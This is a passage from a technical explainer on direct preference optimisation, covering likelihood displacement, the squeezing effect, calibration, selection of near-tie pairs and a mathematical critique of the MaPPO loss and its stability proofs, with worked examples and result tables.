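*DPO-Shift* (2025) confirms the effect and reports that both answers also lose probability on test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probabilities of individual chosen answers over four epochs (passes through the data). Under ordinary DPO, 99.63% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three. The paper proposes SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model on a chosen answer as its probability falls. With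 SquaredPO, the share was 4.21%. These figures come from one experimental setting, but they suggest that an early fall under ordinary DPO rarely reverses.

### Similar answers

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets or long answers. Razin and colleagues ruled out all three by training on a single prompt whose two answers were one token each. The chosen token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Variants such as "yes" gained the most probability, so this drop was harmless. When the one-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

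The cause is how a network scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training the network to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what the tokens share, including their negative meaning.

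In a made-up two-dimensional example, suppose the token vectors are $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1.2,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,0)$ for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" gives an update in the direction $(-0.2,-1)$. A step of size one changes the score of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −1.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 89%, 1% and 10%, they end at 85%, 0.3% and 14%. The update makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also lowers the probability of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

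For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over each answer,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=h_w\cdot h_l-\lVert h_w\rVert^2.$$

This score is the bracket from the single-pair calculation with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation makes the considerable simplification that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, but its predictions held up. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The chosen answers' log-probability always fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits between the two answers, the measure associated with *Smaug*, did not predict the falls.

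The most worrying experiment concerned safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model on the pairs. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and rates on test prompts fell similarly. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

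Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has improved many models. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers to a problem are correct and the probability a correct answer loses can easily go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to worsen mathematics and reasoning. Its overview still lists several proposed causes of displacement, with pairs of similar answers as the likely largest contributor.

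### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, which depends on how unlikely the rejected answer already is. A language model turns token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gains the most probability, and the rest can lose probability.

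The table shows one step of size one on a made-up distribution over four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains ten, mostly from B and C. Lowering the probability of A, the most likely token, raises all the others. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove it for simple logistic regression and argue that it explains what happens in offline DPO, where people or other models wrote the rejected answers, which have low probability under the model being tuned.

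DPO also pushes the chosen answer's probability up. If both answers are single tokens and each token's score can move independently, the two pushes together always raise that probability. But once two longer answers diverge, the rejected answer's remaining tokens follow different text from the chosen answer's, so no direct upward push balances the downward push on them.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. None gained probability during DPO. They then gave the model each chosen answer up to a given token and recorded the log-probability of the most probable next token, to find where the probability had gone. The sum of these over the answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.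 The chosen answer's log-probability had risen more slowly in supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. DPO was raising the probability of tokens that were already likely, whether or not they belonged to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason tuned models sometimes repeat themselves.

Their counterintuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down improbable answers. With ChatGPT as judge, this model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on the chosen answers before DPO, and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The advantage had shrunk by the sixth epoch, especially with Claude as judge.

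*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes its own answers, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends it to models that process images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks the gradients of such pairs, but often not enough to make them harmless.

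### Why some fall is unavoidable

A fall in average log-probability can also occur when nothing has gone wrong. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, consider the average implicit reward over answers drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

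This follows from the definition of the divergence on the right, which is the average of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the same answers. Inverting the fraction changes the sign. The average change in log-probability is zero before training and negative as soon as the model differs from its reference. For example, if two answers start at 50% each and move to 75% and 25%, their log-probabilities change by +0.41 and −0.69, an average of −0.14. The average is negative because a logarithm falls more when a probability drops by 25 points than it rises when the same probability gains 25 points.

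This result applies only to the average over all answers, so individual good answers can still become more probable. In the three-answer example, B and C both do so at the exact optimum, even though the average is −0.27. *From r to Q* concludes that chosen answers must become less probable by adding the condition that the reference model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers, which supervised fine-tuning on those answers is meant to achieve. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers declined when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without it, the implicit rewards of chosen answers stayed above zero.

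*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) overstates the argument in saying that it shows DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answer's likelihood, because it leaves out the condition. Tajwar and colleagues point out that this condition is usually not met in practice. Developers often sample both answers from the reference model, and even a model fine-tuned only on chosen answers may not match their distribution exactly.

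The identity is still informative when both answers come from the reference model. On fresh pairs, the chosen and rejected implicit rewards must then average $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, and they differ by the margin, so

$$\text{mean chosen reward}=\tfrac12\,(\text{mean margin})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

With a mean margin of 0.7 and $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answers become more likely on average if the divergence is below 3.5 and less likely if it is above. So if the curve for the chosen answers falls, the model has moved a long way relative to what it has learned about the pairs, but the answers that became more likely could be good or bad. To find out which, someone has to read them or measure an outcome such as the refusal rate.

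### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Critics often call DPO badly calibrated. Calibration can mean that good answers have suitably high absolute probabilities, that margins match the strength of preferences, or that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In the worked example, the chosen and rejected answers have log-probabilities of −18 and −27 in one outcome and −25 and −34 in the other. The margins are identical, so the outcomes are equally well calibrated to preference strength, but the chosen answer is about 1,100 times more probable in the first.

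Displacement is evidence about absolute probability. Chen and colleagues trace it to DPO's exclusive use of relative likelihood and propose noise contrastive alignment (NCA), whose loss contains each answer's implicit reward separately. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the version for preference pairs is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

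For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the chosen answer's implicit reward is $\log 2$, about 0.69. At $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answer is then 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model. In the reported experiments, NCA kept the chosen answers from becoming less likely and did better than DPO on mathematics and coding.

Cal-DPO sets explicit targets. With $\rho$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, Xiao and colleagues minimise

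$$-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the squared terms in Cal-DPO's loss push the model towards making the chosen answer 148 times more probable than under the reference model and the rejected answer 148 times less probable. In the UltraFeedback run, DPO's rewards for chosen answers fell below zero, while Cal-DPO's stayed positive and kept rising. Xiao and colleagues also report that Cal-DPO did better than DPO on reasoning benchmarks.

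They define calibration as $\rho=r/\beta$, where $r$ is the true reward, but the exact optimum has $\rho=r/\beta-\log Z$. The two agree only if $\log Z$ is zero, and because comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of $r$, somebody has to set that level to make it so. The fixed targets also conflict with the identity above, because they average zero over each pair, while the log-ratios of answers drawn from the reference model must average less than zero once the model has changed. A model can meet the targets on its training pairs only by taking probability from answers outside the training set.

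With only win-or-lose labels, Cal-DPO also doesn't make margins match preference strength, because it gives every pair the same targets, as IPO does. Replacing those fixed values with actual reward scores would solve this problem.

In principle, DPO handles margins well. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step using the true preference probabilities raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the model implies, and lowers it when it is lower. If an answer should win 60% of its comparisons but the model implies 80%, the step correctly lowers its probability. In practice, we can seldom tell from the data that the true figure is 60%, which is the same difficulty described for single verdicts.

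Confidence is a separate matter, as Xiao and colleagues note when they distinguish their definition from the usual one in work on language models. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time is overconfident, whether or not its training answers became less likely. A model can also shift probability from one correct wording to another without changing its accuracy. The squeezing effect does give a reason to expect overconfidence where engineers read confidence from token probabilities, since it concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. But Ren and Sutherland measured likelihoods, and showing that tuning causes overconfidence would require comparing confidence with accuracy before and after tuning.

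### Are near-ties harmful or useful?

The refusal experiment gives a reason not to train on near-ties. When both answers were refusals, a separate reward model picked the winner, and picking at random gave similar results. The labels on those pairs carried almost no information about whether to refuse, yet training on them lowered the refusal rate. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, seem to recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, on the grounds that the answers in these pairs are the hardest to tell apart and so the most useful for training.

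Qi and colleagues computed the margins using a selector (a Llama-3 model already trained with DPO) and its reference model. They then used the selected pairs to tune a different eight-billion-parameter model. The table gives that model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compared its answers with a baseline's on a set of instructions.

| Training data | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
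|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

Selection beat random choice by about one point on every dataset. The comparison with the full data is less clear, because on Skywork even a random tenth of the data did better than all of it. The selected pairs were also less useful for training reward models. Qi and colleagues say their subset beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in the scores they print, it is ahead in 11 of 20 and behind on the overall score for three of the four datasets.

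Their theoretical argument is that the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient is larger for small margins. But $m$ is the margin under the model being trained, not under the selector, and it starts at zero for every pair. The gradient also contains the difference $g_w-g_l$, which is small when the answers are nearly identical.

The selected pairs also need not be near-ties. Qi and colleagues rank margins by signed value, so they first select the pairs with the most negative margins, where the selector strongly favours the rejected answer. If the selector misorders at least a tenth of the dataset, it misorders every selected pair. Such pairs may hold useful corrections or wrong labels, but the selector is undecided on few of them.

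The implicit gap, or margin, measures how far tuning has shifted a model's odds between two answers, while the external gap is the difference between their scores from a reward model or a person. A correct proof and one with a fatal slip may have very different external scores but a margin near zero, because the selector missed the slip. Qi and colleagues' results support training on such pairs, but provide little evidence about external near-ties like the printer answers. The refusal experiment is closer to that case, although it does not separate the effect of close scores from that of similar text.

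According to the squeezing argument, the damage is greatest on yet another set of pairs, those whose rejected answer is already very unlikely. Such an answer is often much worse than the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* claims that using prior knowledge to soften the push on the rejected answer markedly reduces squeezing. MaPPO sets the strength of that push by the external reward gap, so it softens the push most on near-ties. When the rejected answer is both very unlikely and far worse, the gap is large and nearly the whole push remains.

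## How does MaPPO put a reward gap into the loss?

MaPPO multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by the reward gap and leaves the chosen answer's term alone. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss on one preference pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\Delta\,\hat r_l\big),\qquad \Delta=r_w-r_l\in[0,1],$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are scores from a separate reward model. Lan and colleagues arrive at this loss by adding what they call a log-prior to the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. How the loss behaves depends only on the formula, whatever the status of that prior.

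When the chosen answer has the highest possible score and the rejected one has the lowest, $\Delta=1$ and the loss is exactly the DPO loss. When $\Delta=0$, the rejected answer drops out of the loss and only $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)$ remains, so training pushes the chosen answer up but never pushes the rejected one down. This is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with a weight that shrinks as that answer becomes more probable. MaPPO treats the two printer answers almost this way, because their $\Delta$ is only 0.04.

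Lan and colleagues motivate MaPPO with pairs in which both answers are good, where it makes sense to lower the losing answer's probability only slightly. But two bad answers scored 0.05 and 0.01 have the same gap as two good ones scored 0.95 and 0.91, so the loss raises one bad answer's probability at full strength and barely lowers the other's. Lan and colleagues criticise DPO for ignoring the absolute size of rewards, but their own loss also contains only a difference between scores.

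### A shared fall now raises the loss

If both answers' log-probabilities fall by the same amount $k$, the DPO loss does not change. In MaPPO, the same fall lowers the expression inside $\sigma$ by $\beta(1-\Delta)k$, so the loss rises. The table applies this to the earlier worked example, where the reference log-probabilities were −20 and −22 and $\beta$ was 0.1.

| Final log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | MaPPO loss, $\Delta=0.9$ | MaPPO loss, $\Delta=0.04$ |
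|---|---|---|---|
| −18, −27 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| −25, −34 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

DPO gives the same loss to two models that have the same log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected answers. MaPPO gives a lower loss to the model that makes the chosen answer more likely, and the difference is slight when the reward gap $\Delta$ is large and clear when it is small. MaPPO's loss can still fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, but only if the rejected answer loses more than $1/\Delta$ times as much log-probability as the chosen one, which is more than 25 times as much for a gap of 0.04.

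The coefficient also weakens the side effect that causes likelihood displacement. Writing $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $u$ for $\hat r_w-\Delta\hat r_l$, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\Delta\,g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

At $\Delta=0.04$, the chosen answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer's gradient is more than 25 times as long as the chosen answer's. Training on a near-tied pair is therefore very unlikely to make the chosen answer less probable. If the two texts are similar, the rejected answer will usually become more probable too, which is reasonable when both are correct.

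### The push on a near-tie

The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\Delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The gap appears twice, once in front of the rejected answer's gradient and once inside $u$, where it affects the weight on both answers.

Suppose that, partway through training, a near-tie with $\Delta=0.04$ has log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one. Both answers have become less likely than under the reference model, the rejected one much more so. At $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −3. DPO's margin is 2.5, so it already gives the verdict a probability of 92%, and its weight $\sigma(-2.5)$ is only 0.076. For MaPPO, $u=-0.5+0.04\times3=-0.38$, which gives a weight of 0.594.

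| Loss | Upward push on the chosen answer | Downward push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| MaPPO | 0.0594 | 0.0024 |
| DPO with the whole loss multiplied by 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

MaPPO pushes the rejected answer about a third as hard as DPO does, and the chosen answer almost eight times as hard. The stronger push on the chosen answer may be desirable, because that answer has lost probability and MaPPO is restoring it. But it is a larger intervention on a pair whose answers hardly differ in quality.

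*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), in the last row, weights the whole preference loss by a normalised reward gap, in a setting where candidate solutions can be scored exactly with very little compute. When two answers score nearly the same, this weighting gives both little influence on training, whereas MaPPO reduces only the rejected answer's influence.

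Lan and colleagues say that MaPPO's gradient norm has a smaller upper bound than DPO's, and that this makes updates less aggressive. The bound is indeed smaller for equal weights $\sigma(-u)$, since it adds the lengths of the two gradients after multiplying one of them by $\Delta$. The actual update need not be smaller, even at the first step, when both methods have a weight of 0.5. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, MaPPO's update is longer than DPO's whenever

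$$c>\frac{1+\Delta}{2}.$$

For a reward gap of 0.04, the threshold is a cosine of 0.52 between the gradients of the two responses, above which MaPPO's update is longer than DPO's. At a cosine of 0.9, MaPPO's update is more than twice as long, because DPO's upward and downward pushes on two similar texts mostly cancel.

Near-ties also continue to influence training for longer. Before tuning, the chosen printer answer had a log-probability of −14.3. Even if training raised its probability to 100%, its implicit reward would reach only 1.43, and the pair's weight would still be about 0.19 unless the rejected answer's probability fell as well. In DPO, a pair's weight approaches zero as the margin grows. MaPPO thus shifts some training effort from clear-cut pairs to the chosen answers in near-ties.

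### Two proofs of stability

An appendix to the MaPPO paper looks for a point at which the gradient vanishes. Lan and colleagues set the bracket in the gradient to zero for a single pair and infer that the optimal model $\pi_*$ satisfies

$$\log\pi_*(y_w\mid x)=\Delta\log\pi_*(y_l\mid x)+c$$

for some constant $c$. They contrast this with DPO, for which the same reasoning gives the equation with $\Delta=1$, and conclude that MaPPO guarantees a bounded ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

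The inference fails, because two gradients that match at one setting of the parameters do not fix a relation between the log-probabilities themselves. The equations would also support the opposite conclusion. Subtracting $\log\pi_*(y_l\mid x)$ from both sides gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_*(y_l\mid x)}=c-(1-\Delta)\log\pi_*(y_l\mid x).$$

For DPO the right-hand side is the constant $c$. For any smaller $\Delta$, it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

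For any $\Delta$ above zero, $u$ keeps rising and the MaPPO loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, just as in DPO, so no finite pair of log-ratios minimises the loss. MaPPO only changes the speed. If the chosen answer's log-probability stays at its starting value, a DPO-trained model reaches 95% confidence when the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by about 29. With MaPPO and a gap of 0.04, it has to fall by about 736. Training stops long before most pairs get that far, so the slowdown is useful in practice, but it doesn't limit how far the rejected answer's log-probability can eventually fall.

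Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) analysed the same limit for DPO in *3D-Properties*, differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities instead of their logarithms. As the rejected answer's probability $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the slope for the chosen answer shrinks in proportion to $\pi_l^{\beta}$, while the slope for the rejected answer grows in proportion to $\pi_l^{\beta-1}$. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, the chosen answers at first gained probability, then lost it to answers that appeared in no pair. Repeating the calculation for MaPPO replaces $\beta$ with $\Delta\beta$ in both exponents, so for any positive gap the chosen answer's slope still vanishes and the rejected answer's slope still grows without bound. Part of that growth comes from differentiating with respect to a probability close to zero. If the loss is differentiated with respect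 to log-probabilities instead, both slopes shrink together.

The other proof concerns how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on that rate. Lan and colleagues assume that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has a Lipschitz constant $M$ and derive

$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)(1+\Delta)M\ \text{ for MaPPO},\qquad 2\beta M\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

The derivation treats $\sigma(-u)$ as fixed, although $u$ depends on the parameters. They note that the logistic function has a slope of at most one quarter, but no term for its change enters the bound. Including one requires a further assumption, that the gradients $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ never exceed some length $G$. The constant for MaPPO is then

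$$\beta(1+\Delta)M+\tfrac14\beta^2(1+\Delta)^2G^2,$$

and setting $\Delta=1$ gives DPO's. MaPPO's worst case is still the smaller of the two, so the repaired proof supports a weaker version of the claim. It does not show that MaPPO is steadier at any particular point in training. The printed comparison also keeps the factor $\sigma(-u)$ for MaPPO and drops it for DPO. With the factor in both, the near-tie in the table above has a value of $0.062M$ under MaPPO and $0.015M$ under DPO.

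### What happened to the probabilities

Lan and colleagues report the log-probabilities of the two printer answers before and after training.

| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

DPO made the chosen answer practically impossible, and MaPPO prevented this. But the rejected answer is also correct, and its log-probability still fell by 278 under MaPPO. The log-probability gap between the two answers grew almost as much as under DPO, even though their scores were only 0.04 apart. Most of the fall in the rejected answer probably came from training on other pairs, which a coefficient on this pair cannot prevent. The pair's own gradient probably contributed little. After DPO, the pair's margin was about 29, so its weight in the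 gradient had fallen to practically nothing long before training ended. Under MaPPO, the pair pushed the rejected answer down only 4% as strongly as it pushed the chosen answer up.

Lan and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by reward gap and measured the average change in log-probability per token relative to the starting model. This test gives a fairer picture than one example.

| Reward gap | Chosen: DPO | Chosen: MaPPO | Rejected: DPO | Rejected: MaPPO | Chosen answers that fell: DPO | Chosen answers that fell: MaPPO |
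|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.183 | +0.030 | −0.435 | −0.076 | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.156 | −0.008 | −0.503 | −0.249 | 57.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.126 | −0.050 | −0.577 | −0.434 | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.091 | −0.085 | −0.687 | −0.648 | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The best direct evidence for the mechanism is that MaPPO greatly reduced displacement on near-ties and made little difference to pairs with large gaps, as the formula predicts. The rejected printer answer has roughly a hundred tokens and lost about three units per token, which is far from typical of near-ties.

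In the bottom row, only 6.5% of the chosen answers became less likely under DPO, yet the average change in log-probability per token was −0.091. Those answers must therefore have lost at least 1.4 per token on average, which cuts the probability of a typical token by about three quarters. The corresponding minimum for MaPPO is 1.9. Both methods seem to have made a small number of clearly better answers much less likely, in the group where MaPPO softens the push least.

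Lan and colleagues also measured the gradient on the rejected answer at the start of training. MaPPO reduced it by 94.4% in the group with the smallest reward gaps and by 23.5% in the group with the largest. These reductions follow from MaPPO's definition, although the paper presents them as confirmation of the mechanism. At the starting model $u$ is zero under both losses, so the reduction for each pair is exactly $1-\Delta$.

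### From eight answers to one coefficient

In the experiments, the model samples eight answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unmodified. A reward model scores all eight, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The two are therefore nearly tied only when all eight answers have similar scores, as they might for an easy arithmetic question or one that the model always gets wrong.

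Raw reward scores can be any size, so Lan and colleagues pass the score of each answer in a pair through the logistic function to bring it between 0 and 1. The difference between the two results is $\Delta$. $\Delta$ therefore depends on the level of the raw scores as well as the distance between them. Raw scores of 1 and −1 give a $\Delta$ of 0.46, while raw scores of 5 and 3 give 0.04. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better answer has an 88% chance of being preferred in both cases.

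If the printer scores went through this transformation, the raw scores were about 2.94 and 2.31, which gives the higher-scored response a 65% chance of winning. Lowering both scores by the same amount to centre them on zero would leave that chance unchanged but raise $\Delta$ from 0.04 to 0.16. MaPPO's coefficient therefore depends partly on the absolute level of reward, which comparisons do not determine.

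Lan and colleagues stress that MaPPO adds no hyperparameters (settings that an engineer has to choose), which is true once $\Delta$ is given. But the scale of the logistic function is also a choice, even if the default is to leave it at one, because doubling the raw scores before applying the function would change the coefficients.

The extra computation is negligible when a reward model has already ranked the answers, because MaPPO reuses the same scores. On eight H100 processors, a batch of 128 pairs took 39 seconds to score and 14 seconds to train on, with or without the coefficient. A dataset of human comparisons without scores needs one additional pass through a reward model. That model may give the rejected answer a higher score than the one the human preferred, which makes the gap negative and puts it outside the range the method assumes.

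In the offline version, the initial model writes all the answers. The paper's online algorithm repeatedly draws a prompt, samples answers from the current model, scores them, computes $\Delta$ and updates the parameters. The experiments use the iterative form, which takes less compute and has three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. Each round has new reward gaps but uses the same loss.

### Adding the gap to SimPO, IPO and CPO

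Lan and colleagues apply the coefficient to three other preference losses, again by multiplying the rejected answer's term. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set amount $\gamma$. With the gap, its loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\Delta\,\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

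where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Without a reference model, the coefficient changes the loss from the first step, whereas in DPO both log-ratios start at zero. A log-probability cannot be positive, so when $\Delta=0$ the expression inside $\sigma$ can never exceed $-\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the value in the experiments, the weight on the chosen answer never drops below 0.73. Exact ties then work like supervised training that hardly fades.

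Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu and colleagues developed for machine translation, also works without a reference model and already includes a supervised term with weight $\lambda$. The modified loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\Delta\,\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Here a small gap strengthens a tendency that CPO already has.

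For IPO, with $\rho$ again for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the loss becomes

$$\left(\rho_w-\Delta\,\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO uses a squared error instead of a Bradley-Terry likelihood, so MaPPO's derivation does not carry over and the coefficient is added only by analogy. At $\Delta=0$, the resulting loss gives the chosen answer its own target, the same one as in Cal-DPO. Of these versions, including DPO's, only this one has a finite target at every gap for the term that compares the answers. Pushing the rejected answer down too far raises the loss again.

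### The same form with a preset coefficient

The form of the MaPPO loss is older than MaPPO. Yan and colleagues proposed a variant of DPO in 2024 with separate values of $\beta$ for the chosen and rejected answers. Setting the rejected answer's value to $\Delta$ times the chosen one's gives the MaPPO loss. *DPO-Shift*, which appeared five months before MaPPO, is closer still. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-f(\lambda)\,\hat r_l\big),\qquad 0<f(\lambda)<1,$$

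where $f(\lambda)$ is the same for every pair. It can stay fixed throughout training, or rise or fall linearly between a minimum and one. The only difference from MaPPO's loss is that MaPPO sets the coefficient separately for each pair, from the reward gap.

*DPO-Shift* includes a theorem that compares one step of each method. Relative to DPO, a coefficient below one changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to $(1-f)\,g_w\cdot g_l$, and a smoothed measure of how well the model separates the answers in proportion to

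$$(1-f)\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

On UltraFeedback test pairs, with a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second bracket was negative for 81.7%. Softening the push on the rejected answer therefore usually helps the chosen answer but weakens the separation between the two. In the remaining 28.6% of pairs, pushing the rejected answer down does not lower the chosen one, so softening does not help the chosen answer. The same trade-off applies to MaPPO at the first step, with $\Delta$ in place of $f$.

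Reducing the coefficient only slightly, to a fixed 0.95, gave the trained model a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen test answers, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the model assigns the answers higher probability. Raising the coefficient slightly above one, to 1.05, had the opposite effect, and the Llama model soon produced unreadable text.

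Models that gave the chosen answers higher probabilities did not always write better answers. The table shows GPT-4o's scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

| Fixed coefficient | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Every fixed coefficient below 0.8 did worse than DPO on both models. For Qwen, no fixed value beat DPO, although a coefficient that rose from 0.95 to 1 scored 7.04. These results are a reason for caution about MaPPO, whose coefficient for the printer pair is 0.04. They do not rule it out, because a uniform coefficient of 0.5 also weakens the push on clearly worse answers. MaPPO largely avoids that problem.

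*DPO-Shift* also suggests choosing a coefficient for each pair, but bases it on the gradients. The coefficient would be below one when $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive and above one when it is negative. This would target displacement directly. The reward gap is an indirect guide because two answers with similar scores can have very different texts. *DPO-Shift* leaves the idea to future work, and Lan and colleagues do not cite the paper. Training with the dataset's average $\Delta$ for every pair would show how much of MaPPO's effect comes from matching the coefficient to the pair, and how much comes from pushing rejected answers down less overall.

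## Is the MaPPO loss a maximum a posteriori estimate?

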